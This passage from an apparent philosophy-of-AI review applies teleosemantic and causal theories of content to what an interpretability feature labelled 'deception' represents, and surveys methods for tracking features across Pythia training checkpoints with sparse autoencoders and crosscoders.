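Cappelen and Dever look for something like a first naming in the history of SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants as high or low risk. Programmers label past cases, and training brings the network's ratings closer to the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this process anchors the "high risk" output to the property of being high risk, although the network never points at or intends anything.

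The output's reference then depends on details of the labelling. Suppose a programmer labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk although they repaid their loans. If the output refers to the property shared by all cases with that label, it may refer to being either high risk or one of A, B and C, in which case rating C as high risk is correct. If it refers to the property the programmer meant to mark, the same rating is an error.

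The formula that scores the network may matter as well. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to "high risk" for a person who is in fact high risk. Two common penalties are

Brier: (1 − p)²

log-loss: −log p

If the probability a network gives to the correct label falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises from about 0.98 to 0.998, or less than 2%. The log-loss penalty, with logarithms to base 10, rises from 2 to 3, or 50%. Cappelen and Dever consider two rules, one for each penalty. Under each rule, the output represents the simplest property that fits the labels well as measured by that penalty. If SmartCredit makes extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, the Brier rule might yield "high risk" and the log-loss rule "bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk". Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever rule gives the people using the network more knowledge, so the choice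 depends partly on those people's purposes and surroundings, which are not part of the network's training.

To apply this theory to a feature, researchers would need to know who labelled the training examples, what they meant by the labels, which labels were wrong and how the scoring treated errors. The feature would misrepresent an example if it fired on that example but the property it was anchored to was absent. No such record exists for the "deception" feature, because nobody marks passages as lies in ordinary language-model training. Cappelen and Dever work out their proposal for a network's outputs and leave internal states as a harder problem.

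The theory may better suit features that respond to names. A feature for "Aristotle" forms because people wrote about Aristotle, and their uses of the name trace back to the man. Since Devitt does not require a borrower to intend to keep the name's reference, a network might borrow the reference from those writers. The evidence for what the feature represents would then be the training text and the history of the name before anyone built the network.

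### What a state indicated during learning

Dretske's theory doesn't need anyone to name anything. It starts from a strict relation that he called indication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines as follows. A state R indicates a condition C if C in fact obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

That is, C is certain given R. Indication can't be wrong, because a state does not indicate a horse unless a horse is there.

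In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske allowed for error by dividing a state's history into a learning period and the time after it. While a child is learning about horses, a teacher can provide clear examples and correct mistakes until the child's "horse" state occurs only when a horse is present. What the state indicates during this period becomes its content. If a cow seen at night triggers the state years later, the state still represents a horse even though it doesn't indicate one, so it is an error.

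To apply this to a feature, researchers would need to know when its learning period began and ended, and everything that made it fire in between. In the invented history, if the period ended before the jokes appeared, the feature could mean that somebody is lying, and its later responses to jokes would be errors. If the period ended after the jokes appeared, the feature would mean something covering both lies and jokes, and those responses would be correct. Even if the period ended early, the feature's meaning would not be fully settled, because every lie in the novels also involved a mismatch.

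Fodor objected that there is no principled way to say when the learning period ends. A child's use of "horse" becomes more reliable gradually, and adults continue to correct it. Whoever picks the end date therefore decides which responses are errors, which the theory was supposed to determine. Fodor also pointed out that if a cow had appeared at night during the lessons, it would have triggered the state too. It is hard to see why the teacher's choice of examples should prevent the state from meaning "horse or cow at night".

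A network's training stops at a recorded step, which seems a clearer boundary, but developers choose that step for reasons unrelated to any particular feature, such as cost and overall performance. A feature may have settled long before, and the developers may resume training months later. Counting all of training as the learning period creates a different problem, because the period then includes the feature's errors. If the feature fires on 9,000 lies and 1,000 honest statements during training, P(lie | firing) is 0.9. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the feature never indicated lies.

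Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but not if they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske responded that a state can unambiguously represent the more distant condition only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby cues would cover everything the state is supposed to respond to.

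For a text-only model, researchers would need to know whether training kept connecting the "deception" feature to new verbal signs of lying. If the feature responded only to a fixed set of phrases, Dretske's argument would give no reason to think it represents lying rather than those phrases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether this ability to learn new signs solves the problem. Requiring the ability also seems to imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent anything, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

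### Etiological function

Teleosemantics takes its notion of function from biology. An item's etiological function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier items of its type. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and left descendants with similar hearts. The sound is useful to doctors, but it is a side effect because it does not explain why animals have hearts.

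A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Its causal role, meaning what it does now within the body, does not include pumping, so that role cannot be the standard by which the heart is failing. Teleosemantics uses this difference between what an item is supposed to do and what it does to explain misrepresentation.

Pumping also circulates oxygen and keeps the animal alive, and selection favoured hearts for those effects as well. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) identifies an item's specific function as the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis that treats the item as a single part. If the lungs fail, the blood carries too little oxygen, but the heart may still be performing its specific function of pumping blood.

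Philosophers also disagree about which part of the past gives an item its function. Some count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. Others count learning as well as evolution. It is unsettled whether gradient descent is similar enough to either to give a network's features functions. Even if it is, teleosemantic theories disagree about how a feature's function fixes its content.

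### Content from the systems that use a state

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau focus on the systems that respond to a representation, which they call its consumers. The consumer may be another animal or another part of the same brain. Papineau's version works as follows:

1. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end E.
3. C is the condition under which B achieves E.
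4. R therefore represents C.

For example, vervet monkeys have an alarm call that makes other monkeys look up. Looking up helps them survive when there is an eagle, so the call represents an eagle, even if clouds and aircraft cause most of the calls. Suppose each glance takes a monkey one unit of effort and spotting an eagle in time is worth 1,000 units. If 99 of 100 calls are false alarms, the glances take 100 units in total, so the one real eagle still makes them worthwhile. The false alarms count as errors because they contribute nothing to the benefit that keeps the call in use.

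Millikan's version relies more directly on the past. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. On this view, the splash represents danger at that place and time because, on the earlier occasions when diving helped beavers survive, the splash had to correspond to such danger for diving to help in the usual way.

A false representation can also lead to success by luck. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey heads for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The belief that sent it to the stream was still false, because the function of that belief was to guide it to water there. Similarly, a feature that fires on a joke could happen to improve the next prediction without being correct.

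To apply these theories to a feature, researchers would need to know which parts of the network use it, why training kept those parts, and what was true of the text when their responses to the feature improved the predictions. In the invented history, when a character was lying, it helped to predict that somebody would be fooled. On these theories, the feature therefore represents lying, and any firing on a joke is an error.

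A language model's training rewards only the prediction of the next token. If every part of the network exists to serve that end, each feature might represent only which tokens are likely to follow. Papineau's account of specific functions offers a way to avoid this conclusion. A mechanism in the visual system can represent edges because the next mechanism uses its output in ways appropriate to edges when building representations of whole objects. Likewise, a feature could represent lying if the next part of the network uses it to keep track of what each character believes.

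### Content from normal causes

Paul Pietroski devised a case in which the theory of Millikan and Papineau seems to give the wrong answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a mutation in imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu produces a brain state that red things trigger. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it protects them in this way.

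On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what made climbing the hill useful. Pietroski thinks it represents red, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts her theory's result and argues that a state need not represent what causes it.

On Karen Neander's theory, as on Pietroski's view, the kimu's brain state represents red. She holds that a sensory state represents whatever selection favoured the system for responding to. Selection cannot favour a system for responding to something that never affected it, and red affected the kimu's brain state while the absence of snorf never did. The same disagreement underlies the philosophical dispute over whether a frog's brain represents flies, food or small dark moving things.

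Light from a red object also causes the state, so Neander needs to explain why the state represents the object's colour and not the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the red object, and not the other way round. The state misrepresents when something that is not red triggers it, as might happen in a colour illusion.

To apply Neander's theory to a feature, researchers would need to know which property of the text made the feature fire on the occasions that led training to strengthen or keep it. They would also need to check that this property caused the firing and did not merely occur alongside the cause. In the invented history, the feature responded to mismatches, so on Neander's theory it represents a mismatch and its responses to jokes are correct. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the same responses are errors.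 A complete record of training would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every fact in it.

Neander's theory covers sensory representations, but a "deception" feature may be more like a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some concepts cannot be caused by what they represent. For example, tomorrow cannot cause anyone's thoughts about it. A feature that represents what a character will do next would raise the same problem.

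### Functions that learning creates

Nicholas Shea's theory allows a system to acquire functions within a single lifetime. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, representational systems typically have three characteristics. They produce some outcome *robustly*, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A process such as evolution or learning has *stabilised* that outcome. And the system produces it using internal components that have an *exploitable relation* to the world, such as a correlation with some condition. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes just meets the standard for robustness, while one that responds only to temperature changes does not.

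According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a being with no history, such as an accidental copy of a person, would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it as feedback stabilised its successful behaviour. The part of the past that fixes content can therefore be quite short, and can occur long after the system comes into existence.

To apply Shea's theory to a feature, researchers would need evidence that the network achieved some outcome across varied inputs, such as accurately predicting how stories about liars continue, and that training stabilised this success. They would then need to find out which of the feature's correlations explains the success. In the invented history, the feature correlates with both lies and mismatches, but the prediction that someone will be fooled succeeds because of the lies. The feature would therefore probably represent lying, and it would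 misrepresent a joke as a lie. Some critics think Shea's conditions are too weak because they count some systems as representational that are not.

Some philosophers keep the link between content and function but drop the dependence on history. On Bence Nanay's theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whether or not it ever has. Similarly, a feature would have the function of tracking lies if doing so would improve the network's predictions. Researchers could investigate that in the finished network, so how the feature formed would be at most evidence of what it represents. Other philosophers have heavily criticised Nanay's account of function, but it shows that someone can accept the link between content and function and still reject the constitutive claim.

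## Whether training is the right kind of past

Philosophers developed etiological theories of content for animals, whose inner states get their functions from evolution or learning. Applying these theories to neural networks requires an argument that training can give features functions too. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, offer one. In outline:

1. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection kept the state because it carried that information.
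2. Gradient descent is a process of selection of this kind.
3. Gradient descent keeps some features because the information they carry improves the network's performance.
4. Those features therefore represent what they carry information about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a state with no such history represents nothing. The constitutive claim depends on this view, but the argument above does not. A supporter of Nanay's theory, for example, could accept the argument's conclusion and reject the view.

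### One network and no rivals

Natural selection usually works on a population of variants. Suppose 10 of 100 beetles are green, the rest are brown, and birds overlook the green ones. If each green beetle leaves two offspring and each brown beetle leaves one, the green share rises from 10% to about 18% in a generation. Green colouring has the function of hiding beetles because that effect explains why it spread. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a single network rather than selecting among several.

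Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard a different contrast between evolution and gradient descent as the crucial one. Mutations are random, while gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. They think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That resolves the worry about randomness, though their argument doesn't address the worry about missing variants.

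The missing variants may not matter much either, because a real competition could produce nearly the same result. Suppose developers make n copies of a network, add a small random change σεᵢ to the weights of each copy, measure each copy's loss, and then adjust the original:

θ_new = θ_old − (η/nσ) Σ L(θ_old + σεᵢ) εᵢ

This moves the original towards the copies that did well. When σ is small, L(θ + σε) is approximately L(θ) + σ ε·∇L(θ). If the entries of ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the contribution of the L(θ) term averages to roughly zero over many copies, and the remaining step is approximately the gradient descent step, −η∇L(θ).

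However, a historical theory can't rely on this similarity alone, since it allows two processes with the same result to confer different functions. It needs a feature's past effects to explain why the feature is still there. The change that gradient descent makes to a single connection shows how they could. Let h be the strength with which a feature fires on an example, w the weight of its connection to a later unit, and δ the rate at which the loss would rise if that unit received more input. Then

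Δw = −η h δ

If the feature doesn't fire, h is 0 and the connection doesn't change. If it fires at 0.8 and more input would have lowered the loss (δ = −0.5), then with η = 0.1 the connection grows by 0.04. If more input would have raised the loss, the connection weakens. The connection's final strength is its starting value plus the sum of these changes, so it depends on how much the feature's earlier firings helped lower the loss. In the invented history of the "deception" feature, firing on lies strengthened the connections that predict somebody will be fooled, and firing on jokes weakened them.

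### Retention inside a single system

The philosopher Justin Garson has defended a broader account of function that fits this picture. On his account, an item can acquire a function through reproduction or through differential retention, in which it lasts longer than others in the same population because of something it does. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but some persist because of their effects while others disappear, so Garson's account gives the survivors functions.

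Retention alone would be too weak a standard for having a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness doesn't have a function. Garson excludes the rocks by requiring that members of a population affect one another's chances of survival, as competing synapses do.

Features in a network come close to meeting this requirement. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.0001, a weight that the training examples don't maintain halves in about 6,900 steps, so a useful connection lasts because examples keep restoring it. Features also affect each other's survival. Once one feature lets the network predict a word confidently and correctly, δ is close to zero, and training does little to strengthen other features that fire on the same text.

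Garson's account, then, makes the second premise plausible, but it doesn't give every feature a function. Without weight decay, a feature might remain only because nothing removed it, including one that was present before training began. Other features might be by-products, like the sound of the heart, if the weights that produce them persist for some other reason. Researchers would therefore have to show for each feature that training kept it because of the information it carried.

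The argument may also apply too widely. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, points out that the argument seems to apply to a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it works, so its internal states also have their present form because they succeeded in guiding behaviour. One response is to accept that the controller represents the temperature in an undemanding sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that having content does not require a mind, understanding or consciousness, and Goldstein and Levinstein allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree. But if such simple devices can have content, showing that a feature has some content is little evidence that its label is right.

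### Facts about words or facts about the world

Suppose many people write, falsely, that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and a language model develops an internal state that leads it to repeat this claim when continuing texts about goldfish. The state is wrong if it represents what goldfish are like, but correct if it represents which words tend to appear near "goldfish" or what people believe about goldfish.

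The reading about words is the closest to what pre-training (the model's initial training) rewards. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory defends such a view of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words based on the contexts they appear in. Mallory classifies them as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it, as an animal's alarm call does. The descriptive part concerns the contexts in which a word appears, so an embedding of "goldfish" would be accurate if the word appears in the contexts the embedding describes, whatever goldfish are like.

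Embeddings also have a structure that seems to match the world. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Mallory argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. If those contents are facts about contexts, the "queen" result reflects how people use the four words, and reflects facts about monarchs only indirectly. But Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so an account of what the whole list represents doesn't settle what one direction within it represents.

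*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly concludes that after pre-training, features in large language models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often expressions appear together. On this view, the "deception" feature would initially represent something about the wording of texts, and it would be correct to fire on an honest text that had that wording.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. They add that the argument that a model can't represent the world because training rewards only prediction would also apply to human minds. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, but people represent many other things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

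Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so. They argue that tracking the world can be the more efficient way to predict text, since there are far more descriptions than situations. For example, if people can describe each of 1,000 situations in 50 ways, a model could memorise 50,000 descriptions, or it could track the 1,000 situations and learn the 50 ways of describing them.

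Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Li and colleagues used separate classifiers to read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. In later experiments, researchers altered the activations as if a piece had changed sides, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training kept these internal states because they tracked the board. They are more tentative about models trained on ordinary text, which has few rules as strict as those of a game.

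The experiment makes it hard to argue that the model only memorised common sequences, but it does not rule out the interpretation that the model's internal state represents the text of the moves rather than the board. A list of moves determines the position on the board, and the position determines which moves can legally follow. A state that tracks the board therefore also sorts lists of moves by how they can continue, and it improves predictions equally well under either description. Altering the activations shows that the model uses this state, which is expected under both interpretations.

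### What fine-tuning rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and training makes the chosen answers more likely. Internal states that help to produce true answers then persist because they help to produce them. Whether an answer about goldfish is chosen now depends on what goldfish are like, so the state that associates them with forgetfulness is an error. The argument doesn't require the model to be reliable, as long as its states persisted through fine-tuning because they carried information about the world.

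Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that a model can have an indirect causal link to things in the world, as people often do. But Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should decide whether a model represents the world, when pre-training accounts for most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, since quite simple animals have states with content. That is a fair reply, but if most features form in pre-training and fine-tuning fixes what they represent, researchers who trace a feature's first appearance are looking at the wrong period.

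*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also holds that fine-tuning changes what features represent, but argues that the features come to represent human beliefs. Judges can reward an answer only if they think it is true. If they are right about 95 of 100 questions, a model that always gives the true answer is rewarded 95 times, while one that always gives the answer they believe is rewarded 100 times. If the judges share the mistake about goldfish, for example, fine-tuning rewards the false answer.

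A defender of world-directed content can say that the judges were supposed to reward truth and sometimes failed. The same choice arose with the mislabelled applicants in the loan example. Cappelen and Dever also consider a programmer who invents extra loan applicants and labels them. There is no fact about whether an invented person would have repaid, so the network may instead learn to recognise people the programmer would consider high risk.

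For the "deception" feature, this choice matters most when a lie is good enough to fool the judges. If the feature doesn't activate on such a lie, that is an error if it represents deception, but correct if it represents what the judges would regard as deceptive. In the second case, a safety team that relied on the feature would miss the lies it most needed to find.

The argument from human beliefs is weaker where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For instance, developers can reward a model for writing a program that passes automated tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot-control models trained on combinations of images, language and records of movement. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve a physical result.

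Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's contents match no human concept, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped our concepts. If so, the "deception" feature might represent something real that helps with prediction but has no English word.

### Contact with the world at second hand

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a real process of selection but denies that it connects a language model to the world. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so the frog suffers when its detector is wrong. A language model's training tests only its text. Any standard of accuracy comes from human raters, who have dealt with the world themselves, and the model's connection to the world derives from theirs. Cojocariu adds that a fly triggers the frog's detector directly,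 whereas fires affect a language model only through what people have written about them.

Borrowing the standard doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. Cappelen and Dever mention wasps that people train to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. The wasps have no interest in explosives, but their trained response plausibly concerns TNT, or at least its smell. Cappelen and Dever also list several possible sources of an AI system's purpose, including its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the purpose of the people and the system taken together. If the last is right, the raters are part of the larger system whose purpose matters, and their contact with the world is not borrowed from outside it.

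The wasps do smell TNT, however, so they don't show that a system can represent things it meets only in text. To argue that it can, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to what people learn from books and from each other. Most people's thoughts about quarks or ancient cities depend on long chains of testimony, but they are still about those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model depends on such chains completely, which no animal does.

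Cojocariu argues that even a faithful causal trace is not enough for reference, because a photograph preserves the structure of a scene with a cat in it without referring to the cat. But Goldstein and Levinstein use a photograph of an identical twin to make the opposite point, because causal theories can explain which twin it represents. The cat photograph therefore does little to support Cojocariu's objection unless there is a further reason to separate representing the cat from referring to it.

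In another of Cojocariu's examples, settlers take a language model to Mars. The settlers adapt their use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" to the thin atmosphere and low gravity, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than a world. But a person who knew about the outdoors only from old books would make the same mistake and would still be talking about the outdoors. Teleosemantics predicts such errors, since a state that selection shaped in one environment can misrepresent another, as when a frog snaps at a pellet.

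### Words that inherit their reference

A different argument connects language models to the world without appealing to selection. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, as described in Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), argue that a model's input is more than bare strings of letters, because people wrote those strings while referring to things. What a word refers to depends on its history in a community, and a speaker need not have encountered the thing. People refer to Napoleon without having met him, so a model that writes "Napoleon" might refer to him too. Koch uses Kripke's theory to defend a stronger version, in which a model's uses of proper names and some general terms inherit their reference from its training data.

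Critics reply that a speaker inherits a word's reference only by intending to use it with the same reference as earlier speakers. Kripke used this condition to explain why someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't referring to the emperor. Devitt's theory drops the condition, so it avoids the objection. But a causal link to earlier uses can't be enough, because the aardvark's name has one too. Something also has to keep the model's use of a word consistent with those earlier uses. Training could do this without any intention, since a model that predicted aardvark behaviour after the emperor's name would have a higher loss on most texts about Napoleon.

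A model's words may refer even if its features do not. The word "Paris" on a printed page refers to Paris, although nothing inside the printer represents the city. When a model writes "Paris", it produces the same public word that appeared in its training text, so its use of the word can inherit that word's history. A feature has no comparable history, because it formed inside the network and no community of speakers has used it to refer to anything. Rhee makes the related point that inherited reference does not explain what organisation inside the model allows that reference to guide its behaviour.

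The neuron that promotes "John" in texts about both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel makes the same contribution to both, even though the word refers to different things. That contribution may be only that "John" is likely to come next. Coelho Mollo and Millière use features to explain words, arguing that a model's words have meaning of their own because internal states that already have content help to produce them. Someone could therefore accept that a model's words inherit their reference but reject the claim that its features represent anything beyond text.

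A feature closely tied to a single name, such as "Aristotle", might still inherit what it represents from that name. The "deception" feature has no such word to inherit from. It fires on lies in passages that never mention lying, and researchers attached the word "deception" to it only when they labeled it.

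## Following a feature through training

To use a feature's history as evidence, researchers first have to identify the feature in earlier checkpoints. Suppose the "deception" feature is one of 50,000 directions in a dictionary for a finished model. A checkpoint from early in training has its own activations and candidate features, and researchers have to decide which of those candidates, if any, is an earlier form of the "deception" feature.

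A neuron keeps the same place in the network throughout training, so it is easier to follow than a learned direction, which has no fixed place. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) relied on this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, a study of the multilingual language model family BLOOM. For each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", they scored how well each neuron's activity picked out the sentences that contained the concept. As training went on, the same neurons increasingly scored well for the same concept in different languages. What a neuron responds to early in training may therefore have little to do with what it responds to later, even though its place stays the same.

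### Three criteria of identity

Features at two checkpoints might count as the same feature if they have the same firing profile, write along the same decoder direction, or have the same effect on the model's outputs. These criteria can conflict, and each involves choices that affect whether two features count as the same.

In the invented history, the "deception" feature fires only on lies at first and later on some jokes too. In a sample of 1,000 passages, for example, it might fire on all 50 lies at an early checkpoint, and on those lies and 50 jokes at a later one. If a firing counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the feature's firings at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If the later feature fires on 200 jokes instead, the correlation is 0.40. With a cutoff of 0.5, the early and later features would count as the same feature in the first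 case but not in the second.

Suppose the developers also saved a checkpoint partway through the second change, when the feature fired on 50 of those 200 jokes. The correlations from one checkpoint to the next are then 0.69 and 0.58. Both are high enough to count as a match, so the chain connects the first feature to the last, even though the two don't match when compared directly. Whether a feature is judged to have survived can therefore depend on how often the developers saved the weights.

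### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, identified features by their firing profiles. They studied two models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. The models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, have roughly 160 million and 410 million weights. The procedure is as follows:

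1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints.
2. Run the autoencoders on the same 20,000 token positions and record how strongly each feature fires at each position.
3. For every feature u at one checkpoint and every feature v at the next, compute the correlation between their firing profiles:

r(u, v) = Σₛ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √(Σₛ (uₛ − ū)² × Σₛ (vₛ − v̄)²)

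4. Pair the features one to one so that the correlations add up to as much as possible, and keep only pairs with r of at least 0.5.
5. Join the pairs from checkpoint to checkpoint into lineages.

Here uₛ is the strength of u at position s, and ū is its average over all positions. A later feature without a partner counts as new. The pairing is one to one, so if a broad feature splits into two narrower ones, only one of them can be paired with it.

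The main problem is that two autoencoders can learn different features from the same network. For this reason, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call matching features between autoencoders error-prone. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features recur when only the autoencoder's random starting point changes. About 64% recurred with 64 features active at a time, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. With 256 active, someone comparing two checkpoints could conclude that almost every feature had disappeared, even if the network had not changed.

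Matching by direction has a similar problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries for the same model that were equal in size but differed in how many features could be active at once. Two features counted as a match if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. The share of features with a match was 76% for dictionaries of 512 features, 72% for 4,096 and 50% for 32,768.

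Stecher and colleagues also trained each autoencoder on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64). In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on a different model, even autoencoders trained on about 20 times as much data missed most of the features that a much longer run found. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with more training data and from other random starting points, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% between starting points. But the numbers could be similar even if the features were different. Matching the features of two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would be a more direct check, because it would show how many lineages break when the network hasn't changed.

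### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder removes the need for matching by learning a single list of features for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-6.9B. The method works like this:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations xₜ at each token, where t is the checkpoint.
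2. Combine them into one list of feature strengths, shared by all the checkpoints:

h = σ(Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b)

3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from these strengths, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint:

x̂ₜ = h₁d₁ₜ + h₂d₂ₜ + … + hₘdₘₜ + cₜ

4. Adjust the crosscoder to minimise

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(hᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

5. Treat the length ‖dᵢₜ‖, called the decoder norm, as the strength of feature i at checkpoint t.

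The tables Eₜ and the constants b and cₜ are learned, σ sets weak values to zero, and Ω is a penalty that grows with a feature's contribution. Ω includes the decoder norm because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every h and lengthening every d to compensate.

Step 5 depends on both parts of the loss. If a feature helps rebuild the activations only from training step 5,000 onwards, a long decoder vector at earlier checkpoints would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero there. Ge and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to tell, from a single checkpoint's activations, whether a given feature was firing. The classifiers' errors were smaller at checkpoints where the feature's decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm.

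However, a crosscoder uses the same strengths in h for every checkpoint, so a feature has almost the same firing profile throughout training by design. That similarity is an assumption of the method rather than a finding. In the version that Ge and colleagues used, the profile can change only when a low decoder norm at a checkpoint removes the feature's weaker firings.

If the "deception" feature fires on lies at first and later fires just as strongly on jokes, a crosscoder cannot record this as a change in one feature. It could keep one entry for lies throughout and add another for jokes later, or it could replace the entry for lies with one for both lies and jokes. Both solutions can rebuild the activations equally well with the same penalty. A researcher would probably interpret the first as a stable deception feature and a new humour feature, and the second as one feature replacing another.

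Ge and colleagues found real examples of the second case. Several features in Pythia-160M fired on long passages of repeated text, but at different stages of training. One would disappear abruptly and another would take over. A crosscoder with 6,144 features had three of these, and one with 98,304 had eight. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was present at any checkpoint. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and suggest that the model was refining when it responds to repetition. If so, these features may be stages in the development of a single feature, and the number researchers find depends on the size of the crosscoder.

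### What changes around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues found two common patterns in both models. Some features were present at step 0, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

Most features that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is stronger evidence of persistence than 60% may seem, because only 21 of the checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 had to last almost to the end of training to pass 60%.

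By the direction criterion, in contrast, hardly any feature survived the turning point at step 1,000. Directions before and after that step were nearly orthogonal. They then turned slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. But Ge and colleagues measured this on emergent features, most of which had barely begun to form before step 1,000. A feature's direction means little when its decoder norm is close to zero, so the sudden turn may largely reflect the features' first appearance.

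Even when an established feature changes direction, its role may stay the same, because the parts of the network that read it are changing too. In an example from He and colleagues, Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When they decoded the same internal activations with the finished model's output weights, "are" scored higher than "is". If one direction can have different effects when read with weights from different points in training, two different directions may also have the same effect.

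Ge and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 to 5, based on the passages that activated them most strongly. Features that peaked later tended to be more complex. The correlation was a modest 0.31, so the time of the peak accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity.

Particular types of feature followed a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If the "deception" feature was fully formed by step 2,000, that would be some reason to suspect it responds to particular words, such as "lied", rather than to a speaker's intentions. But with a correlation of 0.31, there must be many exceptions.

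### When a feature affects the output

A feature can have a stable firing profile even if the rest of the network ignores it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each crosscoder feature contributed to a grammatical task at different checkpoints. In the task, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect verb form, such as "are" and "is" after a plural subject. For a sentence x, let

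m(x) = log p(incorrect verb) − log p(correct verb)

The feature's indirect effect is the amount by which m rises when its strength is set to zero:

IE = m(x, feature off) − m(x)

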